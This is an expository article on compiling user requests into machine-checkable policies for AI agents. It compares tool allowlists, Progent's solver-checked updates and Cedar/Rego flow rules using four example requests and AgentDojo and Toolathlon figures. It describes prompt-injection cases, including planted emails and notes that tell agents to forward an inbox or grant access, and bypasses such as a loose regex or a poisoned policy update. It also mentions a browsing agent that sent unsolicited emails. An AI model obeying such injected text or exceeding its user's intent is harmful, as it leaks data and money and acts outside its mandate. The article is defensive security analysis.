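# Translating user goals into agent policies: tool allowlists compared with information-flow constraints

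## User goals, tool calls and what a compiled policy must decide

An AI agent is a large language model that can call software functions, or tools, on a user's behalf, for example to read an inbox, search the web, book a hotel or move money. The model chooses its own steps, so one sentence from the user can set off dozens of actions that no person reviews, and some of them may be mistaken or serve somebody else. One defence is to translate the request into a policy before the work starts. A policy is a machine-checkable set of rules that decides whether each action the agent proposes may run. A language model in a separate role, the policy generator, writes the policy, and ordinary software enforces it. Research groups at Google, UC Berkeley and elsewhere have published systems of this kind since 2025. Each had to choose a target language, the formal language in which the generator writes,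 and that choice limits which rules the generator can express.

### Tool calls and the monitor

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The program around the model sends it the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of each tool. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as send_money(recipient, amount). The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model gives a final answer.

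The model only writes out a tool call in a fixed format, and the program around it can execute the call or refuse. The monitor is software outside the model that checks every call against the policy before it runs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the check at this point because everything an agent does to the outside world passes through a tool call, and a call has a name and typed arguments that plain code can compare with a rule. The model's reasoning is free text, which plain code cannot judge.

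### Prompt injection

The same paper gives an example of what can go wrong. A user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack. The agent looks up the user's Slack name and fetches the last twenty emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox, then posts the summary. Because the requested task is done, the user may never notice the theft.

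This is a prompt injection, an attempt to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it reads. It works because a language model receives everything as text and, according to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), lacks a formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers have tried to detect injected text or to train models to ignore it. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests of such defences often use a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can tune the wording against the particular defence. A rule about which calls may run does not depend on the wording of the attack.

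Agents also go wrong without an attacker. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a browsing agent that reached a "not found" page, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. The paper defines a rogue action as any tool call that departs from what the user meant, whatever the cause, and a monitor can stop such a call without knowing why it happened.

### Four requests that no fixed policy fits

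Four requests serve as running examples.

- Inbox request: "Summarise my inbox."
- Refund request: "Refund the person who sent me money last week."
- Medical request: "Find the clinic's intake form online and fill it in from my medical file; nobody but the clinic may see what is in the file."
- To-do request: "Do the tasks on my to-do list."

The refund and to-do requests are adapted from examples in the paper by Tiffany and colleagues, who also contrast the refund with an inbox summary. The medical request is made up for illustration.

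Operating systems have long used monitors to filter what programs may ask the system to do. These filters work because a program's purpose is known when somebody writes it, whereas a general-purpose agent's purpose depends on what the user asks. The refund request requires send_money, but under the inbox request the same call is theft. A fixed policy must either permit send_money, which leaves the inbox summary open to an injected transfer, or forbid it, which makes refunds impossible.

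Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Contextual Agent Security*. They gave an agent on a Linux machine 20 file and email tasks under four regimes, with five trials each. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and 12.0 with policies that a language model wrote for each task. It completed none under a fixed policy that forbade every action that changes anything, because all 20 tasks involved writing something. The researchers also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Unlike the fixed policy against deletion, the task-specific policies blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where forwarding was arguably part of the job. This evidence is thin because it comes from hand-made tasks, a single model and a single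 planted email, though the zero under the restrictive policy doesn't depend on a large sample.

### The translation step

The policy generator reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a policy. The monitor installs the policy before the agent starts to read emails, web pages and files. If the agent proposes a call that the policy does not allow, the monitor blocks it and usually returns the reason so the agent can try another way.

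Cardei and colleagues illustrate the result with a user who wants to give Alice view-only access to a quarterly report. The policy for that request allows a document-sharing call with Alice as recipient and view-only permission, and blocks public links, edit rights and any other recipient. It restricts what the agent may do while completing the task but does not prescribe how to complete it.

Tiffany and colleagues address the objection that using one language model to restrain another is circular. They argue that the model generating the policy is far less exposed than the agent. It receives no outside content, so an attacker has no way to corrupt the policy, and it has a single, well-defined writing task rather than a long series of steps over which it could drift. This argument is good against attackers but weaker against misunderstanding, because if the generator misreads the request,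 the monitor will enforce the wrong policy.

Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that isolation also prevents the generator from predicting actions that depend on runtime data. Their example, which is close to the to-do request, is a user who asks the agent to carry out whatever a manager's email says. Their own system relaxes the isolation slightly by showing the generator some context that the developer has marked as trustworthy, such as the user's known email addresses and the names of files and folders. More context allows a tighter policy, such as one that permits email only to a named team when the generator would otherwise have to permit it to the whole company. It also gives an attacker more places to hide instructions, since even an email address can be long enough to contain one.

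A policy written in advance can refer to data that is not yet available. For the refund request, the generator does not know who sent the money, but it can write a rule that the recipient must be a sender in last week's transactions. *TraceGrant* (2026) states that outside data may supply values the task needs, while the authority to act stays with the user's request. A transaction record can therefore supply the recipient's name but cannot add a new kind of action.

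### What the attacker can and cannot do

All of this depends on the threat model, the assumptions made about the attacker. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the agent's set-up as trustworthy. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some calls. Even a web search may be observable, because it may show up in a website's visitor statistics.

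Tiffany and colleagues assume an attacker who has full control of the agent's model and can make it propose any call. They still trust the generator (so long as no malicious text reaches it), the tools' documentation, and the monitor's position on the only path between agent and tools. Under this assumption, the agent's resistance to injections no longer matters, and security depends entirely on the policy.

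Even then, the monitor cannot prevent some harms. It does not evaluate the user's request itself, so if the user names the wrong file to delete, the monitor allows the deletion. It cannot stop an injection that persuades the agent to give up, because giving up requires no forbidden call. A hijacked agent can also leak a little information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

### Too loose and too tight

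A trajectory is a sequence of tool calls and the results they return. Tiffany and colleagues describe the ideal policy for a request as one that allows every trajectory that properly serves the request and no other. We can judge other policies by how closely they match this ideal.

A policy is too loose if it admits some trajectory that does not serve the request, and too tight if it blocks one that does. For the refund request, a policy that permits only list_transactions and send_money, with no further conditions, is too loose because it blocks email but lets the agent send any sum to any account. A policy that permits send_money but not list_transactions is too tight, because the agent cannot find out whom to pay, and also too loose, because send_money is still unrestricted. A policy can therefore make both errors at once, and fixing one need not cause the other.

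An overly tight policy is easier to notice than an overly loose one, because the agent reports that it could not finish. In the experiment by Tsai and Bagdasarian, some tasks failed because the policy refused a command to create an empty summary file, which the task did not strictly require but the agent kept trying to create. A loose policy may cause no trouble for months, until someone plants an injection that it fails to block, so measuring looseness takes deliberate attacks.

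Even a perfect generator sometimes cannot produce the ideal policy. Comparing arguments cannot show whether a summary of the inbox is faithful, because that depends on what the summary means. A request can also be vague. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two Bobs have written, a policy that reflects the request allows a reply to either, even if an attacker controls one of them.

### Rules about actions and rules about flows

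The examples so far have been action rules, which restrict which calls may run based on the tool, the recipient and sometimes the calls that came before. Flow rules limit where a piece of information may go and what information may influence a call.

The medical request needs a flow rule. The agent must search the web for the form, read the medical file, fill in the form and send it to the clinic, so the policy has to permit all four kinds of call. An action rule can fix where the completed form is sent. But suppose the agent reads the file, fails to find the form, and then searches for the clinic's name plus the patient's diagnosis. A check on tool names alone would allow this search, even though it sends the diagnosis to a search engine. A rule that fixed the exact search text beforehand would prevent this, but the agent could not then try a second query if the first one failed.

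Costa and colleagues formulate one rule for data going out and one for influence coming in. Under the first, a call may send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is entitled to read the information. Under the second, a call with real consequences may run only if both the decision to make it and its arguments come from trusted sources. Their monitor checks such rules using labels that travel with each piece of data. They note that the outgoing rule limits what an agent steered by an injection can give away but does not by itself prevent the steering.

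Neither kind of rule makes the other redundant. An agent that deletes the whole inbox without being asked, before it has read any messages, violates no flow rule, because no untrusted data influenced it and no data left. Tiffany and colleagues criticise defences built only on data flow for this reason. Some systems therefore combine both kinds of rule. *ActGov* (2026) limits each request to the minimum tools and resources it requires, and blocks outbound network actions derived from untrusted injected content, whatever the task. Flow rules can also be specific to a request. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model given the request "Summarize patient Jane Smith's recent visit" wrote two rules for the agent's final answer, one that checks it against a blacklist and one that forbids mention of other patients.

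### AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Most of the numbers used to compare kinds of policy come from two benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built to measure prompt injection, has 97 user tasks in four suites: office workspace (40 tasks), Slack (21), travel booking (20) and banking (16). The tasks are short. One asks the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a text file. This is a small version of the difficulty in the refund request, since the amount and the payee are unknown until the agent opens the file. Each suite also has attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outsider. Pairing these with the user tasks gives 629 test cases.

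Ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards and checks whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did. The judge is not a language model because an injection might fool it too. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes, and the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

The tasks in Toolathlon, introduced in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), are longer and messier. The benchmark has 108 tasks across 32 applications, with 604 tools in total and an average of about 20 turns per task. An agent gets only the tools for the applications its task involves, and a task-specific script checks the outcome. The requests are deliberately vague, like those of real users. One asks for candidate records to be updated from a pile of résumés without specifying a format, so the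 agent has to infer it from entries already in the database. A policy generator given only the request and the tool descriptions does not have those entries. At release the best model completed 38.6% of the tasks, and newer models have since done better.

Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacker goals, one or two per task, such as turning a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. They also changed how security is scored on both benchmarks. They assume that an injection has already succeeded and check whether the policy allows any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal, rather than planting injections and counting how often the agent follows them. This measures the policy separately from the model's ability to resist injections, so their security figures are not directly comparable with ordinary attack success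 rates. On Toolathlon, the same team also designed both the defence and the attacks.

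## Allowlists of tools and arguments

An allowlist names the tool calls an agent may make and denies all others. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built for their Linux experiment, shows the basic design. Its generator, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the request, the trusted context and a few example policies, and writes an entry for each tool within seconds. Each entry specifies whether the agent may use the tool, sets a condition on the arguments, and includes an explanation for human readers.

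For the request "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the allowlist forbids delete_email and includes the explanation that the task involves no deletion. It allows send_email only if the sender is Alice (the user), the recipient has an address at work.com, and the subject line contains "urgent".

This policy lists the tools the agent may call, and its conditions limit the arguments the agent may pass to them. Some later systems also revise the policy while the agent works. Argument conditions and revisions both let the policy fit the request more closely, but they also give the generator more chances to make mistakes.

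### Lists of tool names

An allowlist of tool names is simple to enforce. The program around the agent leaves unlisted tools out of the descriptions it sends to the model, and the monitor refuses any calls to them. AgentDojo includes a defence of this type called tool_filter, which Costa and colleagues also use as a baseline for their label-based system. A language model picks the tools the agent may use for a request before the agent starts. In tests by Shi and colleagues, tool_filter reduced utility more than Progent did and stopped fewer attacks. They attribute this to its lack of argument checks, since it can only withhold a tool or permit every use of it.

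Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, measured how much hiding unnecessary tools reduces unsafe calls by itself. They gave three open-weight models 54 synthetic attack tasks each and counted how often each model proposed an unsafe call. Compared with showing every tool, hiding the unnecessary ones lowered the rate from 50.0% to 44.4% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 88.9% to 59.3% for Llama-3.3-70B, and from 92.6% to 70.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models could still misuse the remaining tools, for example by asking for far more data than the request required. When software also checked the arguments, it accepted none of the unsafe calls.

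*Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes a feature of Omnigent, agent software available as an open-source alpha, that works mostly at the level of whole tools. A policy can allow a tool, require human approval for it, or deny it. In their example, an agent checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary to a dashboard. The agent can also grant people access to tables, which it needs for other jobs. For this job, the policy allows reading, requires human approval for posting, and denies granting access. Sinha and Zaharia planted a note in the table, disguised as an audit notice, that told the agent to grant access to an outside address. The agent complied when there was no policy, but with the policy in place, the monitor blocked the grant and the quality check went ahead.

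In Omnigent, the agent itself drafts the policy from a plain-language description, so a person must approve the draft before it takes effect. The agent has no tool for removing a policy, and a new permissive policy cannot override an existing denial. For agents that run unattended, the owner fixes the policy in advance. This account comes from Omnigent's makers, who describe a single demonstration and report no success rates. They also acknowledge that the policy controls which actions run but not what information passes through them. In their example, customer data could end up in the dashboard summary, and only the person approving the post could stop it.

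### Conditions on arguments

Conditions on arguments can stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs. In Conseca's email policy, the condition on the recipient is meant to keep replies inside the company, so an injected instruction to write to an outsider should fail. Conseca writes its conditions as regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), which are easy to get wrong. In the printed example, the check accepts a match anywhere in the text and the pattern does not require the address to end after "work.com", so an address at work.com.attacker.net would pass. According to the attached explanation, the recipient must be one of the work addresses on the user's list, which is a tighter rule than the pattern enforces.

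The condition on the subject line blocks an urgent reply headed "Re: server outage" but allows an injected message to a colleague if the subject contains the word "urgent". No condition applies to the body. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that explanations and conditions agree, and they suggest replacing regular expressions with a simpler language of prefixes, suffixes and comparisons.

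Conseca also judges each call in isolation. Its designers give the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless emails. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) argues that a hijacked agent could predict what the policy permits and combine innocent-looking calls into an attack. It also raises the objection that using one language model to restrain another is circular. The objection has some force here because Conseca's prototype treats file names as trusted, and a saved email attachment may keep a name that its sender chose.

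Progent has a richer rule language. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and lists conditions that must all hold. A condition can compare an argument with a constant, check its length, look it up in a list, match it against a pattern, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". When the agent proposes a call, the monitor collects the rules for that tool and checks the forbid rules first. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed, and if none applies, the monitor blocks the call. By default, the error message also reminds the agent of the user's task. A rule can instead require stopping the agent or asking the user.

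Shi and colleagues encode these rules in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data, which language models can write without special training. Developers and organisations can add permanent rules, which the monitor checks before the generated ones. If a permanent rule forbids a call, no generated rule can allow it.

Limits written in valid notation can still be wrong, and Zhu and Wang's experiments show how large that gap can be. Their system turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action the user asked for and the limits on them. If the user asks for a summary of a period's records, the certificate permits reading and summarising within those dates and rules out exports and changes. A monitor uses the certificate to hide tools and to check the arguments of every call. Even if an attacker corrupts the model that wrote it, a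 certificate can only narrow what the organisation's standing rules already allow. Keeping the agent to the user's request is a stronger guarantee, which holds only if the certificate is accurate.

The three models correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of 55 test requests, but the limits on resources in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the three at extracting limits, also marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution, and the surrounding software had to override those decisions.

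Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system on 198 attack or ambiguous trials. No unsafe action took effect, but the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which would have waited for a person's approval. In 24 of these, the certificate had missing or weak limits, and the agent tried to create an entry for more than the user had asked. The system completed none of 108 harmless trials on its own, though 36 reached a draft, and 67 failed because the agent's model produced malformed calls. Rescoring the logs with stricter limits eliminated the unsafe drafts but cut the harmless ones from 36 to 15.

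They wrote the tasks and the reference answers themselves. They didn't test the same models without certificates, so the lack of unsafe actions may be due more to the habit of turning risky calls into drafts than to the certificates. The gap between recognising an action and bounding it is more informative than the lack of unsafe actions, because without accurate bounds a list of arguments gives little more protection than a list of tool names.

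### Updating the list while the agent works

A fixed list suits requests that contain all the necessary details, but the request to carry out the tasks in Alice's email doesn't say what the tasks are. Progent's first policy therefore allows only one call, a search for that email. After the search returns the email, an updated policy adds the tools for reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the name, another update restricts Slack messages to that recipient. When the agent reads the planted instruction to forward the inbox, the policy should stay as it is. It has no rule for send_email, so the monitor blocks the call.

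A language model proposes the updates in two steps. It first decides whether a tool call could make an update necessary. It sees the request, the available tools and the call but not the result, so an injection in the result cannot influence this decision. If the model answers yes, it reads the result and the current policy and writes a replacement policy, and an injection can reach the model at this step.

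Progent therefore does not trust the replacement. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not, and an expansion otherwise. By this definition, replacing one permitted recipient with another is an expansion, even though the list stays the same length.

The number of possible arguments is unlimited, so no program can compare the calls that policy P and its update P′ allow one by one. Progent instead uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. A policy allows a call if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does, a condition that translates directly into a formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would not. If there are none, the update takes effect immediately. Otherwise, a person or a standing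 instruction accepts or refuses it.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can shrink but not grow between approvals. Even an attacker with full control of the updating model cannot add a permission unless the approver accepts it.

The guarantee does not make the first policy correct. If that policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, it stays that permissive until an update narrows it, and an attacker may influence that update. If an attacker can alter the result of the Slack lookup, the updating model might restrict messages to the attacker's account. The solver would accept the change as a narrowing because the old policy already allowed that recipient, even though the agent could then message only the wrong person.

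The guarantee also depends on whoever approves expansions, and it doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permitted calls or affect only the agent's written answer. Villa and colleagues criticised Progent because a model had to filter malicious instructions out of tool results when updating the policy. The solver addresses this problem if the approver is careful, but not if the approver accepts every expansion.

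### Progent on AgentDojo and ASB

In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who pays no attention to security. GPT-4o served as the agent's model and also wrote and updated the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. They report that utility held up both with and without attacks. Because every update went through, the solver had no effect on this result, which reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies and resisted injections while updating them.

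Two details of the set-up help Progent. The researchers wrote a permanent rule that allowed harmless read-only tools for every task, so a badly generated policy could not stop the agent from gathering information. They also excluded two attacks from the travel suite that were meant to persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel. They consider these unrealistic because an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could change it directly. However, an allowlist cannot stop such an attack, since the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

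The second benchmark was ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. Here the researchers added no permanent rules, and the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, while utility was comparable to the undefended agent's. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules based on the researchers' knowledge of the tools brought the rate to zero.

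Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy. Without updates, the attack success rate was 2.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the many requests that state their goals clearly. Accepting every update improved both security and utility over keeping the first policy unchanged. Refusing every expansion but applying the narrowings gave the lowest attack success rate of the automatic settings. With human review the rate was zero, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would never permit unrestricted use of send_money and would spot a malicious address.

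Only 6% of the updates were expansions. At that rate, a task with twenty updates would interrupt the user about once. AgentDojo's tasks are short, though, and a request that leaves its details to a document would probably cause more interruptions.

Shi and colleagues also varied the agent model and the model writing its policies. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attack success rate stayed below 5% with every other policy-writing model and was 1% with the best. With GPT-4o writing the policies for other agents, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. Without attacks, utility held steady or dropped slightly.

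They then attacked the updating step directly. One attack added a line telling the model to permit whatever tools the injection needed, and another used an automated search for effective injections. The system still approved all expansions, but these attacks raised the success rate only slightly. The policy-writing model seems to resist injections better than the guarantee requires, at least with these attacks and these models from 2024 and 2025.

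### The four requests as allowlists

The rules below use a simplified form of Progent's notation, and the tool names are illustrative. The inbox request needs one rule:

```
allow read_emails when folder == "inbox"
```

Allowlists work best for requests like this one. The user's sentence identifies everything the agent may access, and no email should change that. An instruction to forward the inbox fails, however persuasive it is, because the allowlist has no rule for send_email. An allowlist of tool names alone would work almost as well.

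The request becomes harder if the user wants the summary in a file. Two of Tsai and Bagdasarian's 20 tasks asked for this, one for notes from emails with a colleague and one for summaries of important messages. The agent completed both in most trials without a policy, but failed in most trials under Conseca and under the fixed policy against deletion.

For the refund request, the generator gets stuck on the second rule:

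```
allow list_transactions when days <= 14
allow send_money when recipient == ?
```

Progent's conditions can refer only to constants and to the arguments of the call being checked, so a rule cannot limit the recipient to "a sender in last week's transactions". The generator must either allow any recipient or omit send_money. Tiffany and colleagues compared allowlists with policies that can refer to earlier results.

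One way around the problem is to omit send_money from the first policy and add it in an update for a particular recipient and amount. Because this update expands the policy, the user has to approve it. This is safe if the user checks the name, but it amounts to asking the user to confirm the payment.

If the first policy allows payments to anyone, restricting the recipient after the agent has read the transactions only narrows the policy, so it needs no approval. But the model that writes the restriction has also read the transactions, and anyone can add text to them by sending a small payment with a message. A message claiming that refunds should go to a different account might lead the model to restrict payments to the attacker, and the solver would accept the change.

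The medical request has more outbound tools to control. Suppose the clinic is called the Northside Diabetes Clinic and the generator has its web address from the user's contacts:

```
allow read_file when path == "medical_file.pdf"
allow web_search when query == "Northside Diabetes Clinic intake form"
allow fetch_page when url match "^https://northside\.example/"
allow submit_form when url match "^https://northside\.example/"
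```

This policy protects the file because it restricts the arguments of every tool that could send data out. Even fetch_page needs a limit, because the agent could otherwise leak the diagnosis by putting it in the address of a page on someone else's server. The restrictions also make the agent less flexible. It is limited to one search query and cannot follow a result to another site, even if the clinic keeps its forms with an outside provider. If the generator does not have the clinic's web address, it cannot write the last two rules until the agent has searched.

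It is difficult to loosen the search rule without exposing the file. The user wants to forbid any query that contains information from the file, but a pattern can check only the query's text, not where that text came from. The word "diabetes" is harmless if it comes from the clinic's name but a leak if it comes from the patient's record. The generator cannot list the sensitive words in advance because it has not read the file.

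After the agent opens the file, an update could forbid queries that contain the file's key terms. This counts as a narrowing, so it would take effect automatically. It would also block queries that contain the clinic's own name, and it would miss synonyms, translations and the diagnostic code E11, which stands for type 2 diabetes.

An update could instead remove web_search altogether once the agent has opened the file. This prevents the leak if the agent has already found the form and the updating model makes the change, which no rule in Progent requires. A permanent rule of the kind used on AgentDojo could even work against this change, because a developer might easily class web search as a harmless read-only tool.

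For the to-do request, the generator can write very little:

```
allow read_file when path == "todo.txt"
```

When a user asks an agent to complete the tasks on a list, the tools it needs beyond reading the list depend on what the list contains. A policy generator that tries to anticipate the tasks must permit email, payments, bookings and whatever else might come up, which leaves almost no restriction. If the policy can be updated as the agent works, each new kind of task requires expanding the allowlist. Automatically refusing these expansions stops the agent after it reads the task list, while automatically accepting them gives control to anyone who can write on the task list.

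Zhu and Wang propose splitting such work into stages, each with its own certificate. The agent may first read and present the options, and it receives permission to change something only after the user has chosen a specific item. For a to-do list, this means the user separately approves every task that has consequences. These approvals are easy to judge if the user wrote the whole list, but if the list is shared, the user has to remember which entries are their own.

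## Authorization rules in Cedar and Rego

Progent's conditions can compare a call's arguments only with constants, so its allowlist could not limit a refund to the person who had paid. Organisations have a similar problem when controlling what their staff can access. Whether Jane may open a file can depend on who owns it and which team she belongs to, and her request contains neither fact. Organisations write such rules in authorization languages, whose rules can refer to facts outside the request. Language models are now commonly used to write rules in two of these languages, Cedar and Rego. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar and, according to InfoQ (2026), contributed it in late 2025 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that makes authorization decisions for other software.

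### How Cedar reaches a decision

According to Cedar's documentation, an application sends Cedar a request to check whether a principal (whoever is acting) may take an action on a resource in a given context, which is a record of further details such as the time. The application also supplies entity data, the stored facts about the users and objects involved. Cedar then evaluates every rule and allows the request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Otherwise, it denies the request.

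In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo. According to the entity data, Kevin owns the photo and has tagged it "Private". One rule permits Jane to do anything with this photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing a photo tagged "Private". Cedar denies the request because a forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar always follows this precedence, denies by default and reaches the same decision regardless of the order in which it evaluates the rules.

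Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. If the application had left the tags out of the entity data, the forbid rule would have failed with an error and Jane would have seen the photo. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because denying every request when any rule fails could let one faulty rule bring down an application with 100 working ones. Cedar reports the errors along with each decision, so an application can still choose to deny, which is the safer choice for a monitor that guards an agent.

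Tool calls fit this form easily. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, the principal is the authenticated caller and the action is the tool. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, conditions can read the tool's arguments from the context and the caller's details from the login token.

An application can also give Cedar a schema, which declares the entity types, their attributes, the actions and the context fields. Cedar's validator rejects any rule that refers to something undeclared, so it catches a misspelt argument name before the rule takes effect.

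A second tool compares whole policies by translating them into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to recognise expansions. The solver can determine whether two policies permit exactly the same requests and, if they do not, usually returns a request on which they differ. Ordinary testing covers only the cases that somebody thought of. Exact comparison is possible because Cedar's designers deliberately kept the language too simple for general programming. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool to check whether a generated policy permits the right requests.

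### How Rego reaches a decision

OPA evaluates Rego rules over JSON data. The request is in a document called `input`, and a second document, `data`, holds facts loaded separately, such as employees' roles. A rule named `allow` is true if every condition in its body holds, and if there are several `allow` rules, only one needs to hold. If none holds, `allow` has no value unless the policy sets it to false by default. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, warn that without this default, the program enforcing the decision may treat the missing value as permission.

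The names `allow` and `deny` have no special meaning in Rego. A forbid rule in Cedar always overrides permit rules, but a `deny` rule in Rego has an effect only if the author makes `allow` depend on it or the enforcing program checks it. Rego is also more flexible than Cedar. A Rego rule can loop through a list, build intermediate results and return an explanation with its verdict. Built-in functions can read the clock or fetch data from a URL, so a rule can obtain some facts itself if its author knows where to find them.

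### The refund request

To limit a refund to the person who paid, the rule needs last week's incoming payments. Suppose the monitor supplies them as a list, with a sender and an amount for each payment. In Cedar, with illustrative names, the policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"list_transactions", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when {
  context.payments_last_week.contains(
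    {sender: context.input.recipient, amount: context.input.amount})
};
```

In Rego, the list is part of `data`:

```
package agent

default allow := false

allow if input.tool == "list_transactions"

allow if {
    input.tool == "send_money"
    some payment in data.payments_last_week
    payment.sender == input.args.recipient
    payment.amount == input.args.amount
}
```

Both policies let the agent read the transactions and return a payment to its sender in the exact amount. The generator can write them before anyone has looked at the transactions, and the user does not have to approve broader permissions later. A payment message claiming that refunds should go to a different account does not change what the policies allow, because the rules compare only the sender and amount fields, which the bank fills in.

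The policies are still a little permissive. If three people sent money last week, they let the agent refund all three. They also let it refund the same payment twice, unless the monitor removes each payment from the list once the agent has refunded it.

Neither Cedar nor Rego can produce the list. If the monitor doesn't supply it, the second Cedar rule fails with an error and the second Rego rule does not hold, so the monitor blocks every refund. The policy is then too strict, but no money is paid out.

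The example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* permits a user called refund-agent to process refunds below $500. The username comes from the login token and the amount from the tool call, so each decision needs no other data. However, the rule does not restrict the recipient. Unless the refund tool has its own check, a hijacked agent could send $499 to anyone, any number of times.

### The medical request

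For the flow rule in the medical request, suppose the monitor tracks labels and attaches two facts to each proposed call: the labels of all the data that may have shaped its arguments, and the receiver, meaning the site or service that would get them. The Cedar policy is then:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read_file", resource)
when { context.input.path == "medical_file.pdf" };

permit (principal,
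  action in [Action::"web_search", Action::"fetch_page",
             Action::"submit_form"],
  resource);

forbid (principal,
  action in [Action::"web_search", Action::"fetch_page",
             Action::"submit_form"],
  resource)
when {
  context.labels.contains("medical") &&
  context.receiver != "northside.example"
};
```

The Rego version needs a helper rule, here called `leak`:

```
package agent

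default allow := false

outbound := {"web_search", "fetch_page", "submit_form"}

allow if {
    input.tool == "read_file"
    input.args.path == "medical_file.pdf"
}

allow if {
    input.tool in outbound
    not leak
}

leak if {
    "medical" in input.labels
    input.receiver != "northside.example"
}
```

These policies give the agent more freedom than the allowlist did. It can run any number of searches and follow links to other sites, as long as nothing from the file has influenced the call. The policies block a search for the patient's diagnosis but let the agent enter it in the clinic's form.

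The refund policy blocked everything when its facts were missing, but both of these policies allow the leak if the monitor leaves out the labels. Cedar's forbid rule fails with an error, so Cedar skips it and the second permit rule allows the search. In Rego, `leak` has no value without the labels, so `not leak` is true and the search is also allowed.

In Cedar, the author can fix this by moving the test into the second permit rule:

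```
when {
  !context.labels.contains("medical") ||
  context.receiver == "northside.example"
};
```

Now a missing label list disables the permission, so the call fails. A Rego policy needs explicit conditions that `input.labels` and `input.receiver` exist. Cedar's forbid rule is still worth keeping because no permit rule added later can override it.

The flow rule takes only two lines in either Cedar or Rego, and the hard part is producing the labels. If the monitor labels only exact copies of the file's text, a search query that paraphrases the diagnosis has no label, and both policies allow it.

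### The facts behind a decision

AWS describes standard Cedar policies as stateless, meaning that they consider only the current request. InfoQ notes that this makes decisions repeatable, which auditors value, but prevents the policies from enforcing rules that depend on earlier actions. The article's examples are requiring approval before an action, staying under a running total, and ending contact with outsiders once the agent has accessed confidential data. These limits apply when the request describes only the current call, but a monitor can add a summary of earlier calls to the request.

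*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that translates an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a written policy into Cedar. In the paper's test case, an agent works with patient records, and one rule forbids any call about a patient other than the one the session began with. The rule tests a single true-or-false field, `current_call_patient_mismatch`. Cedar is stateless, but this field lets its verdict depend on the agent's earlier calls. Before each decision, ordinary code goes through those calls, finds the patient's identifier and sets the field.

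This method moves the difficult part out of Cedar and into the code that determines what counts as a mismatch, or as the user's confirmation of a change. Cedar's validator and solver cannot check that code.

The rules by Mondl and colleagues have the same weakness as the medical example. Their policy starts with a rule that permits everything, and forbid rules then remove permissions. Many of the forbid rules first test whether the session facts exist, and the schema makes these facts optional. When the facts are missing, those rules never apply and the general permission stands. The monitor blocks calls when the policy engine reports an error, but a missing optional field isn't an error. The schema also has fields for labels and taints, but the rules about patient identity don't use them.

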